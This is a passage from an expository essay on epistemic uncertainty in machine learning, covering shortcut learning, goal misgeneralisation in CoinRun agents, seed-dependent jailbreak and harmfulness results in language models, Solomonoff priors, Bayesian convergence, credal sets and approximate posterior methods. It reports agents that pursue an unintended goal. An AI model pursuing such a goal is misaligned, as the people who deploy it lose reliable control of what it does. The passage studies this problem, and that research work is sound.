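They tested this on coloured handwritten digits, where a network had to judge whether a digit was above or below 5. Colour was easy to learn but unreliable, while shape was harder to learn but decisive. Networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had many. In a second set-up, the images also carried watermarks that were hard to learn but predicted the answer better than shape did. With enough data, the networks switched from shape to the watermarks, which would be useless in a new environment. Across both set-ups, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The change was gradual, though, and near the switching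 point a network could use both cues.

For the containers, colour and surface predict the records equally well, so the denominator is zero and no amount of similar data will make a network switch from the easier cue to the harder one. Marty and colleagues' networks stopped relying on colour only because it sometimes predicted wrongly.

### The coin and the right-hand wall

The same problem affects systems that learn to act. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent received a reward only for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so "reach the coin" and "go to the right" fitted the rewards equally well.

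When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent's skills carry over to the new situation, but it pursues the wrong goal. "Go to the end wall" also fitted the training data, so they tested this goal by making the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

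In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59% of them. A program that only moved and jumped to the right, at random, got it in 55.5%, so the agent probably got most of its coins by accident. Some of these researchers work for a company with its own remedy for the problem, but the comparison does not depend on that remedy.

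A small change to the training levels can correct this. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was placed. Like a test of a blue rough container, these levels distinguish between the competing explanations. But somebody has to realise that reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end are different goals before they can design such levels.

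### Colour, shape or something else

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that it had learned to seek the colour and not the shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this choice by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. Given a red line and a yellow gem, most agents again went for the gem. When the line was green, many went for the line and others for the gem, although the agents differed only in their random seeds. This is probably because computers store yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line through its red component, its green component or both. When agents had to choose between a red and a green line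 on a plain black background, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

Some of these agents seem to have used both colour components, so networks do not always commit to one explanation. The result also shows how easily people can get the list of explanations wrong. Much of the behaviour depended on a distinction that no human observer would see, and the obvious candidates, "yellow things" and "lines", did not capture it. That distinction did not explain all of the behaviour. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained only a few agents would probably never see such a case.

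### Do scale and pretraining narrow the spread?

Pretraining makes copies more alike. Copies of the pretrained BiT network disagreed with each other on 6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 25% of ObjectNet, compared with 16% and 51% for ResNet-50. But BiT was also larger and more accurate, and all its copies started from the same pretrained network, so they may have inherited one explanation from it even though the data fit several.

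Studies of language models support this suspicion. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared the safety behaviour of 150 models prompt by prompt. The average correlation was 0.98 between models that differed only in their post-training seed, but 0.81 between models from different pretraining runs on the same data. Developers who repeat only post-training will therefore underestimate how much a model's safety behaviour could have differed.

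Fine-tuning the same model with different random seeds can lead to different behavior. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that, in the most extreme case, changing only the seed changed a billion-parameter model's harmfulness score from 0.73 to 0.82.

At least among small language models, larger ones seem more likely to settle on similar predictions across training runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the word predictions of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, training five copies of each size from different seeds. Early in training, the copies became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then diverged as they began to use context. The larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest never did. For rare words,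 the copies ended up further apart than before training. Overall accuracy improved throughout, so measuring it did not reveal the divergence.

These models are tiny by current standards. Ramanauskas and Şimşek thought it infeasible to retrain frontier models many times, so it remains uncertain how far these results apply to the largest models.

### Do good models mostly agree anyway?

Differences between good models would matter little if the models agreed on nearly everything they encountered, and there is solid evidence for part of this. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 copies of a network on CIFAR-10. Their accuracy on a fixed test set varied, but Jordan estimated that their true accuracy on new images of the same kind had a standard deviation of only 0.03 percentage points, so picking the best seed would gain almost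 nothing.

The copies were equally accurate overall but still disagreed about individual images. For example, 36% of them classified one photograph correctly. Accuracy also varied more on unfamiliar material. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.03 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.26 on sketches.

Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, prove a stronger version of the reply. Let $D$ be the average squared difference between the predictions of two models, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and let $\bar f$ be the model that averages them. Writing MSE for mean squared error,

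$$D(f_1,f_2) = 2\left(\text{MSE}(f_1)+\text{MSE}(f_2)-2\,\text{MSE}(\bar f)\right)$$

Two models can disagree only to the extent that averaging their predictions would reduce the error. The average of two neural networks of the same size is a network twice that size. So if doubling the size would barely reduce the error, two networks that are nearly as good as possible for their size must nearly agree. The proof does not show that ordinary training finds such networks.

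The theorem also concerns average disagreement over cases like those in training. Like the guarantee of caution for Scientist AI, it therefore establishes little about rare cases. Two models can easily satisfy it and still give opposite answers about a blue rough container.

Agreement between models on difficult cases does not show that they are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do this more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the fifteen had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

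## When can the weights on the explanations be trusted?

The 50% risk for a blue rough container depends on prior weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which the laboratory assumed. Before relying on such a figure, we would want to know where the weights should come from and whether data will correct them if they are wrong.

### Weighting explanations by length

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that would, in principle, work for any problem. He represented each explanation as a computer program and gave it a weight proportional to 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an explanation ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. The laboratory's priors fit this scheme if the descriptions of B and C are 0.3 and 2.3 bits longer than A's, respectively.

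Solomonoff's full scheme has no fixed list. It covers every program that a universal computer $U$ can run, meaning a computer that can imitate any other. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the prior for a string of data $x$ as

$$\lambda_U(x) = \sum_{\rho \in D_{U,x}} 2^{-\ell(\rho)}$$

where $D_{U,x}$ contains the minimal programs that make $U$ print a string starting with $x$, and $\ell(\rho)$ is the length of program $\rho$. Roughly, this is the probability that $U$ would print the data if someone fed it random bits. Data get a high prior if a short program produces them, or if many programs do.

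One objection is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Neth considers a string of ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones. In a language with different basic operations, the second program could be shorter, and a learner using that language would expect a one next. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point in the 1950s with the word "grue". Every emerald seen so far has been both green and grue, because "grue" applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed.

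In one language for describing the containers, A and B might be equally long and C two bits longer. The weights on A, B and C are then 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, and the risk for a blue rough container is 55%. Another language might have a single word for "red or rough", making C two bits shorter than A and B. The weights are then 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and the risk is 80%.

Defenders of the scheme reply that the choice of language changes description lengths by at most a constant, the length of a translator, because any universal language can run programs written in another if a translator comes first. The harm a poor prior can do to prediction is also limited. An average over explanations gives the data at least $w$ times the probability that any one of them gives, where $w$ is that explanation's prior weight. Sterkenburg (2026) shows in *Solomonoff Induction* that the averaged forecaster's total penalty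 can therefore exceed that explanation's by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. If C is true and started with a weight of 0.1, the laboratory's total penalty will exceed C's by at most about 3.3 bits, however many containers it heats.

A constant can still be large compared with the evidence. Sterkenburg points out that for a given string, the difference between two languages can be "literally anything". If a language gave B a head start of 100 bits over A, the laboratory would need 24 safe blue rough containers in a row to cancel it, because each adds only about 4.2 bits in A's favour. Blue smooth and red rough containers add nothing, so the laboratory's usual data would never reduce the effect of the language.

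*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests reducing the problem by putting existing knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, in front of the data. The combined string is then long, so the choice of language should hardly affect the prediction of what comes next. This seems right for the containers to the extent that existing knowledge bears on them, since a good deal is known about how paint and scratches affect a heated vessel. Solomonoff himself did not want to remove the choice of language. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), he found an objective reference machine but dismissed it because it contained no prior information.

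Another difficulty is that no program can compute these weights. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that also rules out any computable substitute able to learn every sequence a program can generate. For any predictor that a computer can run, a second program can run that predictor at each step and print whichever bit it rates as less likely. The predictor never learns the resulting sequence, even though a program generates it.

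Neth combines the two difficulties into a dilemma. Solomonoff priors based on different languages converge as data accumulate, but their computable approximations may not. A defender can therefore have guaranteed eventual agreement or a usable method, but not both. Sterkenburg concludes that every learning method we can use is biased towards some patterns, and that studying what a method's bias is and which data it suits is more useful than approximating an unbiased ideal. Preferring short descriptions is still sensible, but it does not make the resulting weights objective.

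### When data correct a bad prior

A poor prior matters less if the data eventually overrule it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, state conditions under which the posterior weight on the true explanation tends to 1, with probability 1:

- The explanations are finite in number, or can at least be numbered one after another.
- The true explanation is among them and has a prior weight above zero.
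- No two explanations give the same probabilities to everything that might be observed.
- The observations are independent draws from the same source.

This is because each observation multiplies the ratio between two explanations' weights by the ratio of their likelihoods. On a logarithmic scale, the true explanation's lead grows with each observation by an average of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. If A is true, each blue rough container adds an average of 3.8 bits to its lead over B. The familiar kinds add nothing, so if the record contains only those, the third condition fails and the theorem does not apply.

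A related theorem requires neither independence nor distinguishable explanations. Sterkenburg notes that if the true explanation is on a countable list, the averaged predictions for the next observation converge to the correct ones with probability 1. The laboratory's forecasts for its usual containers will therefore be right in the long run, whichever of the three explanations is true. The guarantee covers only the sequence that the laboratory actually observes, which may never include a blue rough container.

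If observations are not independent, one unlucky observation can permanently lower the weight on the true explanation. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which only the first observation distinguishes the truth from its rival. In the container example, suppose A is true and the laboratory has only one blue rough container to test before it returns to the familiar kinds. There is a 5% chance that a hidden flaw makes this container burst. If it bursts, the weight on A drops from 0.5 to 0.05 and stays there.

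They also prove that such damage is limited. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the weight on the true explanation never falls below $\delta$ times its prior, even if the observations depend on one another. For A, with a prior of 0.5, setting $\delta = 0.1$ gives at least a 90% chance that the weight never falls below 0.05. A cautious system can therefore take seriously every explanation that retains a modest weight, instead of waiting for one to receive nearly all of it.

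Both results assume a countable list of explanations. A neural network's parameters vary continuously, and Bengio and colleagues call it a "delicate problem" to work out which truths a posterior will converge to in such a space. Standard convergence theorems exist for statistical models with a fixed number of parameters, but they require smoothness and other conditions.

### A fair coin that is not on the list

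The condition that matters most is that the truth is on the list. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen otherwise with a fair coin and a learner that considers only two explanations. One gives heads a probability $p$ above one half, the other gives it $1-p$, and each starts with a weight of 0.5. If $S$ is the number of heads so far minus the number of tails, the ratio of the two weights is

$$\frac{P(\text{mostly heads} \mid D)}{P(\text{mostly tails} \mid D)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{S}$$

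Because the coin is fair, $S$ moves up and down at random, and its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of flips. The weight on each explanation comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely many times.

With $p = 0.7$, six more heads than tails are enough to give the first explanation a weight of 99.4%. The chance that the learner has more than 99% of its weight on one of its two false explanations is 62% after 100 flips and 87% after 1,000. More data make false certainty more common here, and the learner's measured epistemic uncertainty is usually close to zero.

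The weights swing endlessly because the example is symmetric. If the coin came up heads 55% of the time, the weights would settle on the 70% explanation, the closer of the two, and the learner would forecast 70% forever. This form of the problem is probably more common, and it is harder to notice because the weights are stable.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that a Bayesian learner's predictions never do much worse than those of the best explanation on its list, even if none of the explanations is right. For the coin, the learner's total penalty exceeds that of the better explanation by at most 1 bit. But both explanations predict poorly, each with an average penalty of 1.13 bits per flip, compared with 1 bit for a forecast of 50%. *Embedded Agency* adds that existing optimality results for actions do require the true explanation to be on the list. A plausible reason is that the learner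 can keep correcting its predictions as it observes events, but choosing an action also depends on forecasts for actions that nobody takes, whose outcomes it never observes.

### What lies outside the frame

Fauriat calls the choice of variables, categories and models the frame. He argues that this choice creates a third kind of uncertainty, besides the aleatoric and the epistemic, about whether the frame itself is adequate. Nothing calculated inside the frame measures this uncertainty. He illustrates it with a turkey that a farmer feeds every morning, an example that goes back to Bertrand Russell. The turkey grows more confident each day that food will come, and is most confident on the morning the farmer kills it. Its statistics are correct, but its frame has no category for holidays, so its confidence doesn't reflect the risk of being killed on one.

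Averaging over explanations does not help, since someone has to choose which ones to average. Fauriat argues that a formal test of whether the frame is adequate does not help either. Such a test has its own finite list of things to check, so it has the same problem.

*What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (Sale, Bülte and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models of systems that change over time, such as a swinging pendulum. More measurements reduce uncertainty about the strength of friction if the equations have the right form. But the model may lack a variable that affects the motion, or treat the pendulum as isolated when something is pushing it. Sale and colleagues write that neither a single model nor more data can settle which model is right.

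Data often show that every explanation on a list is wrong, even though the posterior weights do not. A fair coin flipped 1,000 times should land heads about 500 times. The "mostly heads" explanation predicts 700, give or take about 15, so anyone who compares the two numbers will reject it, and "mostly tails" fails just as badly. The comparison gives people a reason to look for another explanation, though it does not identify the right one.

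The argument is much stronger where the record fits the list of explanations perfectly, as it does for the turkey. It also applies if the age of the seals is what matters, because checking the forecasts against the laboratory's records would not reveal the mistake. To find it, someone would have to think of the seals or heat a smooth blue container that has an old seal.

### Partial remedies

One way to limit false certainty is to make the learner trust each observation less. Statisticians call this tempering the likelihood. They raise it to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1 before multiplying by the prior:

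$$P_\eta(H \mid D) \propto P(H)\,P(D \mid H)^{\eta}$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, an excess of ten heads gives the "mostly heads" explanation a weight of 70% instead of 99.98%. But the excess keeps growing, and after 1,000 flips it is typically around 32 in one direction or the other, which gives the favored explanation a weight of 94% even with tempering. A fixed $\eta$ therefore only delays the swings. With $\eta = 0.1$, the learner also needs ten times as much evidence to reach the same confidence when the list does contain the truth.

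Adding explanations to the list addresses the cause of the problem. If the coin learner's list includes "fair", even with a small weight, the convergence theorem applies and the problem disappears. For the containers, the laboratory could add an explanation D, under which old seals burst and new ones survive. If D fits the record as well as the others and gets a weight of 0.1, the risk for a blue smooth container with an old seal rises from 5% to 14%. The epistemic part of the uncertainty is then no longer zero, so the laboratory can now see a reason to test such a container.

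The laboratory can do this only if it records the age of the seals. Each new explanation also takes weight from the others, and more explanations will survive the same data. Solomonoff's scheme is the extreme version of the remedy, and Putnam's argument shows that no computer program can carry it out in full. Still, the best anyone can do may be to lengthen the list, which makes it less likely that the true explanation is missing.

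Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, does not require an explanation to describe the world completely. An explanation might be only that a coin's chance of heads lies between 30% and 70%. A fair coin fits that explanation even if nobody has listed "fair" as a possibility. The learner assigns no weights to the values within the range. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921.

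Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind. Its beliefs are a set of evaluators, each consisting of a probability distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$. An evaluator gives a plan with reward $f$ the value

$$a(f) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$$

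The agent chooses the plan whose lowest value from any evaluator is highest. When an observation rules out some possible histories, a Bayesian agent discards them, but the infra-Bayesian agent adds the reward it expected from them to the offset. Otherwise the worst case could change between planning and acting, and the agent might abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt.

In the most informative experiment, the agent repeatedly chose between two slot-machine arms, one paying out 70% of the time and the other 30%. Worlds were either "safe" or "risky", and in risky worlds the 70% arm also occasionally cost 1,000 points. Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent, which put no weights on "safe" and "risky", with Bayesian agents that started with a definite probability of being in a risky world. Regret in the table is the expected reward lost compared with a player who knew everything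 about the world.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent greatly outperformed a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but did no better than one with a good prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution lowered its score. Choosing the worse arm loses 0.4 points a turn, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to choosing it 99 times.

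The experiment tests wrong weights more than missing explanations, because both kinds of world were on every agent's list. In another test by Aryal and colleagues, the agent knew only the ranges within which the payout rates lay, and an unknown process could change the rates at every step. The agent always chose the arm with the better guaranteed minimum, and would have done so even if the other arm had kept paying more. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct when an adversary may be setting the rates, but if there is no adversary, the agent is failing to learn. So far the agent handles only very small problems, and like every other method here, it cannot allow for a seal that none of its evaluators covers.

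### Two kinds of 50%

Someone who knows a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it may both give heads a probability of 50%, so it is natural to doubt whether a probability can express ignorance.

Someone who knows a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it may both forecast heads at 50%, but a distribution over the possible chances of heads can show the difference between them. The first person puts all the weight on a chance of 50%, while the second might spread it evenly from 0% to 100%. After ten heads in a row, the first still forecasts 50% and the second forecasts 92%. Bayesians reply that second-order distributions are enough because the difference between knowledge and ignorance lies in how a forecast responds to evidence.

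Evidential networks apply this idea in a single neural network. For two outcomes, the network produces two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$, which define a distribution over the possible chances of the first outcome. The forecast for that outcome is $a/(a+b)$, and the sum $a+b$ serves as the amount of evidence behind it. For a coin flip, values of 1 and 1 express complete ignorance about the coin's bias, while 1,000 and 1,000 express near-certainty that the coin is fair. With more than two outcomes, the network produces one number for each, and these define a Dirichlet distribution.

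In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025), Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues doubt both approaches. They cite evidence that many evidential networks do not become less uncertain as they get more data, and that some need examples of unfamiliar data during training. More fundamentally, they argue that a Bayesian has to choose a prior even in complete ignorance, and that this choice is arbitrary.

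The coin shows why. Spreading the weight evenly over the chance of heads gives a forecast of 50% for heads and 33% for two heads in a row. One could equally well claim ignorance about the chance of two heads in a row, and spread the weight evenly over that. The forecasts then become 67% for heads and 50% for two heads. Both people claim to know nothing, but they disagree. (Manchingal and colleagues direct this objection at Jeffreys' prior, which is a mistake, since Harold Jeffreys designed it to be immune to such changes. It does hold for evenly spread priors.)

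### Sets of distributions

Manchingal and colleagues favour dropping the weights and using a credal set instead, which is a set of probability distributions that are all considered admissible. For a coin known to be fair, the set contains only 50%. For an unknown coin, it contains every chance of heads from 0% to 100%. The chance of two heads in a row then also ranges from 0% to 100%, so it makes no difference whether we start out ignorant of the chance of one head or of two. For the blue rough container, the set runs from 5% to 95%.

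Random sets reach a similar result by giving probability to groups of outcomes. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, illustrates them with a die whose faces 1 and 2 are covered. If the die is fair, an observer will see each of the other faces a sixth of the time and a covered face a third of the time. That third belongs to "1 or 2" as a group, and the observations don't show how to divide it, so the probability of a 1 could be anything from zero to a third. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about a coin would give all the probability to "heads or tails" as a group, and would give half to each only on learning that the coin is fair.

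Manchingal trained neural networks to produce such judgements about images. Ten categories can form 1,013 groups of two or more, so the networks use only selected groups of easily confused categories, 20 in one set-up.

Using a set of weights to represent total ignorance prevents learning. If the laboratory admits every weight for A from 0 to 1, the set includes 0, which no number of safe tests can raise, so the risk for a blue rough container stays between 5% and 95%. The laboratory can learn if it narrows the range, for example to weights for A between 0.3 and 0.7, with the rest divided between B and C. The risk then starts between 32% and 68%, and falls to between 7% and 15% after one safe test and to between 5.1% and 5.6% after a second. But the laboratory has to choose the limits of 0.3 and 0.7, just as it would have to choose a prior.

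Credal sets can also become less precise when information arrives, which statisticians call dilation. Suppose a colleague tosses a fair coin and heats a blue rough container, then reveals only whether the results "match", meaning heads and a burst, or tails and no burst. Before the report, the chance of heads is exactly 50%. If the results match, the coin landed heads exactly if the container burst, so the chance of heads now has the same range as the chance of a burst, 5% to 95%. The range is also 5% to 95% if they do not match. The laboratory knows in advance that either report will make its forecast less precise, so it seems to have a reason to avoid the report. A Bayesian who puts the container's risk at 50% keeps the forecast of 50% for heads either way. Defenders of credal sets can answer that the report ties the coin to something unknown, and that the wider range reflects this.

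A wide range of risk can also leave the laboratory unable to decide. If it ships containers whose risk is below 20%, a range of 5% to 95% falls on both sides of that limit. The laboratory then needs an additional rule, such as preparing for the worst case, and different rules lead to different decisions.

Manchingal and colleagues concede that Bayesian models with priors over priors can represent epistemic uncertainty. They object mainly that these models take a great deal of computation, and they do not propose abandoning Bayesian methods. So there is less disagreement about what can be expressed than you would expect from the slogans, and which representation works better is largely a practical question.

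### A controlled comparison

Manchingal and colleagues report that four networks based on sets detected unfamiliar images better than Bayesian networks and ensembles did on CIFAR-10, and combined accuracy with calibration better. But the networks also differed in how they were trained, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from the sets.

Wang, Wang and colleagues, again including Cuzzolin, removed that difference in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026). They took between four and ten predictions for each image from the same ensemble or Bayesian network, and represented them both as a distribution with equal weight on each prediction and as a credal set that ranged, for each category, from the lowest predicted probability to the highest. They repeated this for six kinds of model, with ten training runs each, and tried three measures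 of epistemic uncertainty for each representation.

One task was to use the amount of epistemic uncertainty to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. A score of 1 means every unfamiliar image received a higher value than every familiar one, and guessing would score 0.5. The table gives the scores for two measures of each kind.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Distribution, Wasserstein distance | Distribution, mutual information | Set, generalised Hartley | Set, entropy difference |
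|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 0.817 | 0.766 | 0.830 | 0.780 |
| CIFAR-10 and clothing | 0.873 | 0.864 | 0.880 | 0.874 |
| Ships and ships from other collections | 0.882 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 0.852 |
| Ships and distorted ships | 0.851 | 0.825 | 0.856 | 0.793 |

The best measure for sets beat the best one for distributions on all four tests, but only by 0.003 to 0.013. The choice of measure mattered more. On the house numbers, switching from mutual information to Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predictions lie from a central one, raised the distribution's score by 0.05. Mutual information is also the measure used for the laboratory's 0.71 bits of epistemic uncertainty about a blue rough container.

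The entropy difference, which subtracts the lowest entropy in the set from the highest, gave poor results because it can assign the same score to sets of different sizes. With two outcomes, a set of probabilities running from 0% to 50% scores 1 bit, the same as one running from 0% to 100%, although it is half as wide. The generalised Hartley measure gives these sets scores of 0.5 and 1, respectively. However, it has to consider every possible group of categories, and the number of groups doubles with each category added.

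In the other task, the system declined to classify the images it was most uncertain about, and Wang and colleagues measured its accuracy on the rest. Distributions with the Wasserstein distance did better in most of the statistical comparisons on this task, but their average scores were never more than 0.0003 above those of the best measure for sets, and neither representation was consistently better across the two tasks.

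The study did not include evidential networks or random sets, because there is no general way to construct them from existing predictions. It also did not test credal sets that a network had learned directly, so it does not refute the case for training networks differently. But it suggests that converting the same predictions from weights to sets gains little. For example, if all five networks in an ensemble have learned explanation A, the distribution puts all its weight on a 5% risk for the blue rough container, and the credal set contains only 5%.

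## How can a neural network hold several explanations at once?

A distribution or a credal set is only as varied as the predictions that go into it. For a blue rough container, some part of the system has to produce B's forecast of 95% as well as A's forecast of 5%. The laboratory can simply list its three explanations and apply Bayes' rule to each. In a neural network, every setting of the parameters counts as an explanation, so the sum over three explanations becomes an integral over all possible settings:

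$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is one setting of all the parameters, $x$ is the new case and $y$ is its outcome. Nobody can solve this integral exactly for a neural network of useful size, and there are too many settings to try them all. Even if each parameter could take only two values, a network with 300 parameters would have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. Modern networks have millions or billions of parameters, so every practical method uses a small selection of settings.

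### Many settings, one explanation

A varied set of parameter settings may still represent only one explanation. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) analyses networks with a single hidden layer. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged, so ten units can be arranged in more than 3.6 million equivalent ways. Doubling the strength of the connections into a unit and halving those out of it also leaves the output unchanged. If the network has more units than it needs, two of them can split the role of one in any proportion. Rügamer shows that uncertainty about the parameters can therefore persist even when unlimited data have determined the right function.

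The important differences are in the networks' predictions. Researchers usually measure them with the calculation that gave the laboratory 0.71 bits of epistemic uncertainty, counting every network's prediction equally. If three of five networks have learned A and two have learned B, their average forecast for a blue rough container is 41% and their disagreement is 0.69 bits.

### Ensembles and dropout

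The most direct way to get several predictions is to train several networks. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) describes the standard method, called a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of networks that differ only in their random seed. An ensemble of five networks needs five times the storage and computation of one. In the experiments that introduced the method in 2017, five networks performed much better than one, and using more than ten added little.

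The fraction of networks in an ensemble that learn an explanation is not that explanation's posterior probability. If three out of five networks learn explanation A, this may only mean that training finds A more easily.

Test-time dropout requires only one set of parameters and one round of training. Dropout, a common training technique, switches off a random selection of units at each step. Developers normally turn it off after training. If they leave it on and run the same input fifty times, they get fifty predictions, each from a different part of the network. Some researchers interpret these predictions as samples from an approximate posterior, but *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) cites later work showing that the approximation can be very poor. One reason for doubt is that the developer chooses what share of the units to switch off, so the spread of predictions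 need not shrink as data accumulate.

Ensembles generally give better uncertainty estimates than dropout, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), but neither is reliable everywhere. *Toward incorporating epistemic uncertainty* (2026) compared them in a model of turbulent flow and found that the ensemble was overconfident in some regions, while dropout was underconfident.

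### Exploring around one trained network

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that somebody has already trained and estimates how far its parameters could move before the fit became noticeably worse. In some directions, a small change ruins the fit, so the data have determined the parameters well. In others, the fit hardly changes. The method represents the posterior as a bell-shaped distribution around the trained setting, narrow in the steep directions and wide in the flat ones. The variance in direction $j$ is

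$$\sigma_j^2 = \frac{1}{\beta\lambda_j + 1/\sigma_0^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the steepness (strictly, the curvature), $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance under the prior, and $\beta$ determines how heavily the data count. Drawing from this distribution gives many slightly different networks, whose predictions one can compare like those of an ensemble.

A full description needs a number for every pair of parameters, or about a trillion numbers for a network with a million parameters. Edeling and Coveney's *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) keeps only the few steepest directions, which can be found without building the full table of numbers. They tested the method on a network of about a million parameters that predicts the strength of concrete. Three directions were enough for their 90% intervals to cover 90% of the held-out measurements.

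To achieve this, Edeling and Coveney departed from Bayes' rule. In the standard formula, $\beta$ grows with the number of training examples, and with that formula the intervals covered only about 60% of the measurements, even with 50 directions. They removed that growth, so their intervals do not narrow merely because there are more data, though they acknowledge that a Bayesian posterior is supposed to narrow in this way. The intervals also come only from varying the parameters. Because individual measurements also scatter by chance, an interval that correctly described uncertainty about the parameters could still miss many of them.

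Keeping only the steepest directions creates a more serious problem when several explanations fit the data. Suppose a small model gives a container $a$ points for being red and $b$ points for being rough, subtracts 3, and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-\text{total}})$. Setting $a=6$ and $b=0$ gives explanation A, while $a=0$ and $b=6$ gives B. Any setting with $a+b=6$ gives about 5% for blue smooth containers and 95% for red rough ones, so the direction from A to B is flat, meaning that moving along it doesn't change the fit. The full Laplace approximation would let the parameters vary along this direction as much as the prior allows, but a method that keeps only steep directions discards it and so loses the difference between A and B.

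Edeling and Coveney avoided flat directions because, when they included many of them, the sampled networks moved so far from the trained one that the approximation broke down and the predictions got worse. Their method may therefore give useful error bars for familiar kinds of concrete, but it is poorly suited to finding a rival explanation.

### Sampling from the posterior

With enough computing power, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can explore a network's possible parameter settings much more widely. It treats the parameters as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape, where settings with higher posterior probability lie lower. If the particle slides for long enough, the time it spends in each region is proportional to that region's posterior probability. Recording its position at intervals gives a sample of networks.

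In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled 720 networks from the posterior for a small image network on CIFAR-10, using 512 of Google's specialised AI chips. The computation was equivalent to more than 60 million training passes through the data. Sampling on this scale is impractical for almost any real use, so they aimed to create a reference for judging methods that need less computation.

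Three separate runs gave very similar predictions on most images, although their parameters had not converged to the same distribution. On some images, some networks from a single run gave the correct answer a probability near 0, while others gave it a probability near 1. Averaging such networks can give a sensible prediction even if nearly all of them are overconfident, as with A and B.

The table compares the reference with four methods that need less computation. Variational inference minimises the Bayesian objective from the container example, but it is limited to simple bell-shaped distributions, so it stores an average and a spread for each parameter. The sampler among the four methods estimates each step from a small batch of examples instead of the whole dataset. Agreement is the share of ordinary test images on which a method chooses the same category as the reference. The reference's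 own agreement figure compares one of its runs with the other two.

| Method | Agreement | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run sampling | 94.0% | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Cheaper sampling (best version) | 92.7% | 89.6% | 76.4% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Variational inference | 88.8% | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| One ordinary network | 85.5% | 83.4% | 71.0% |

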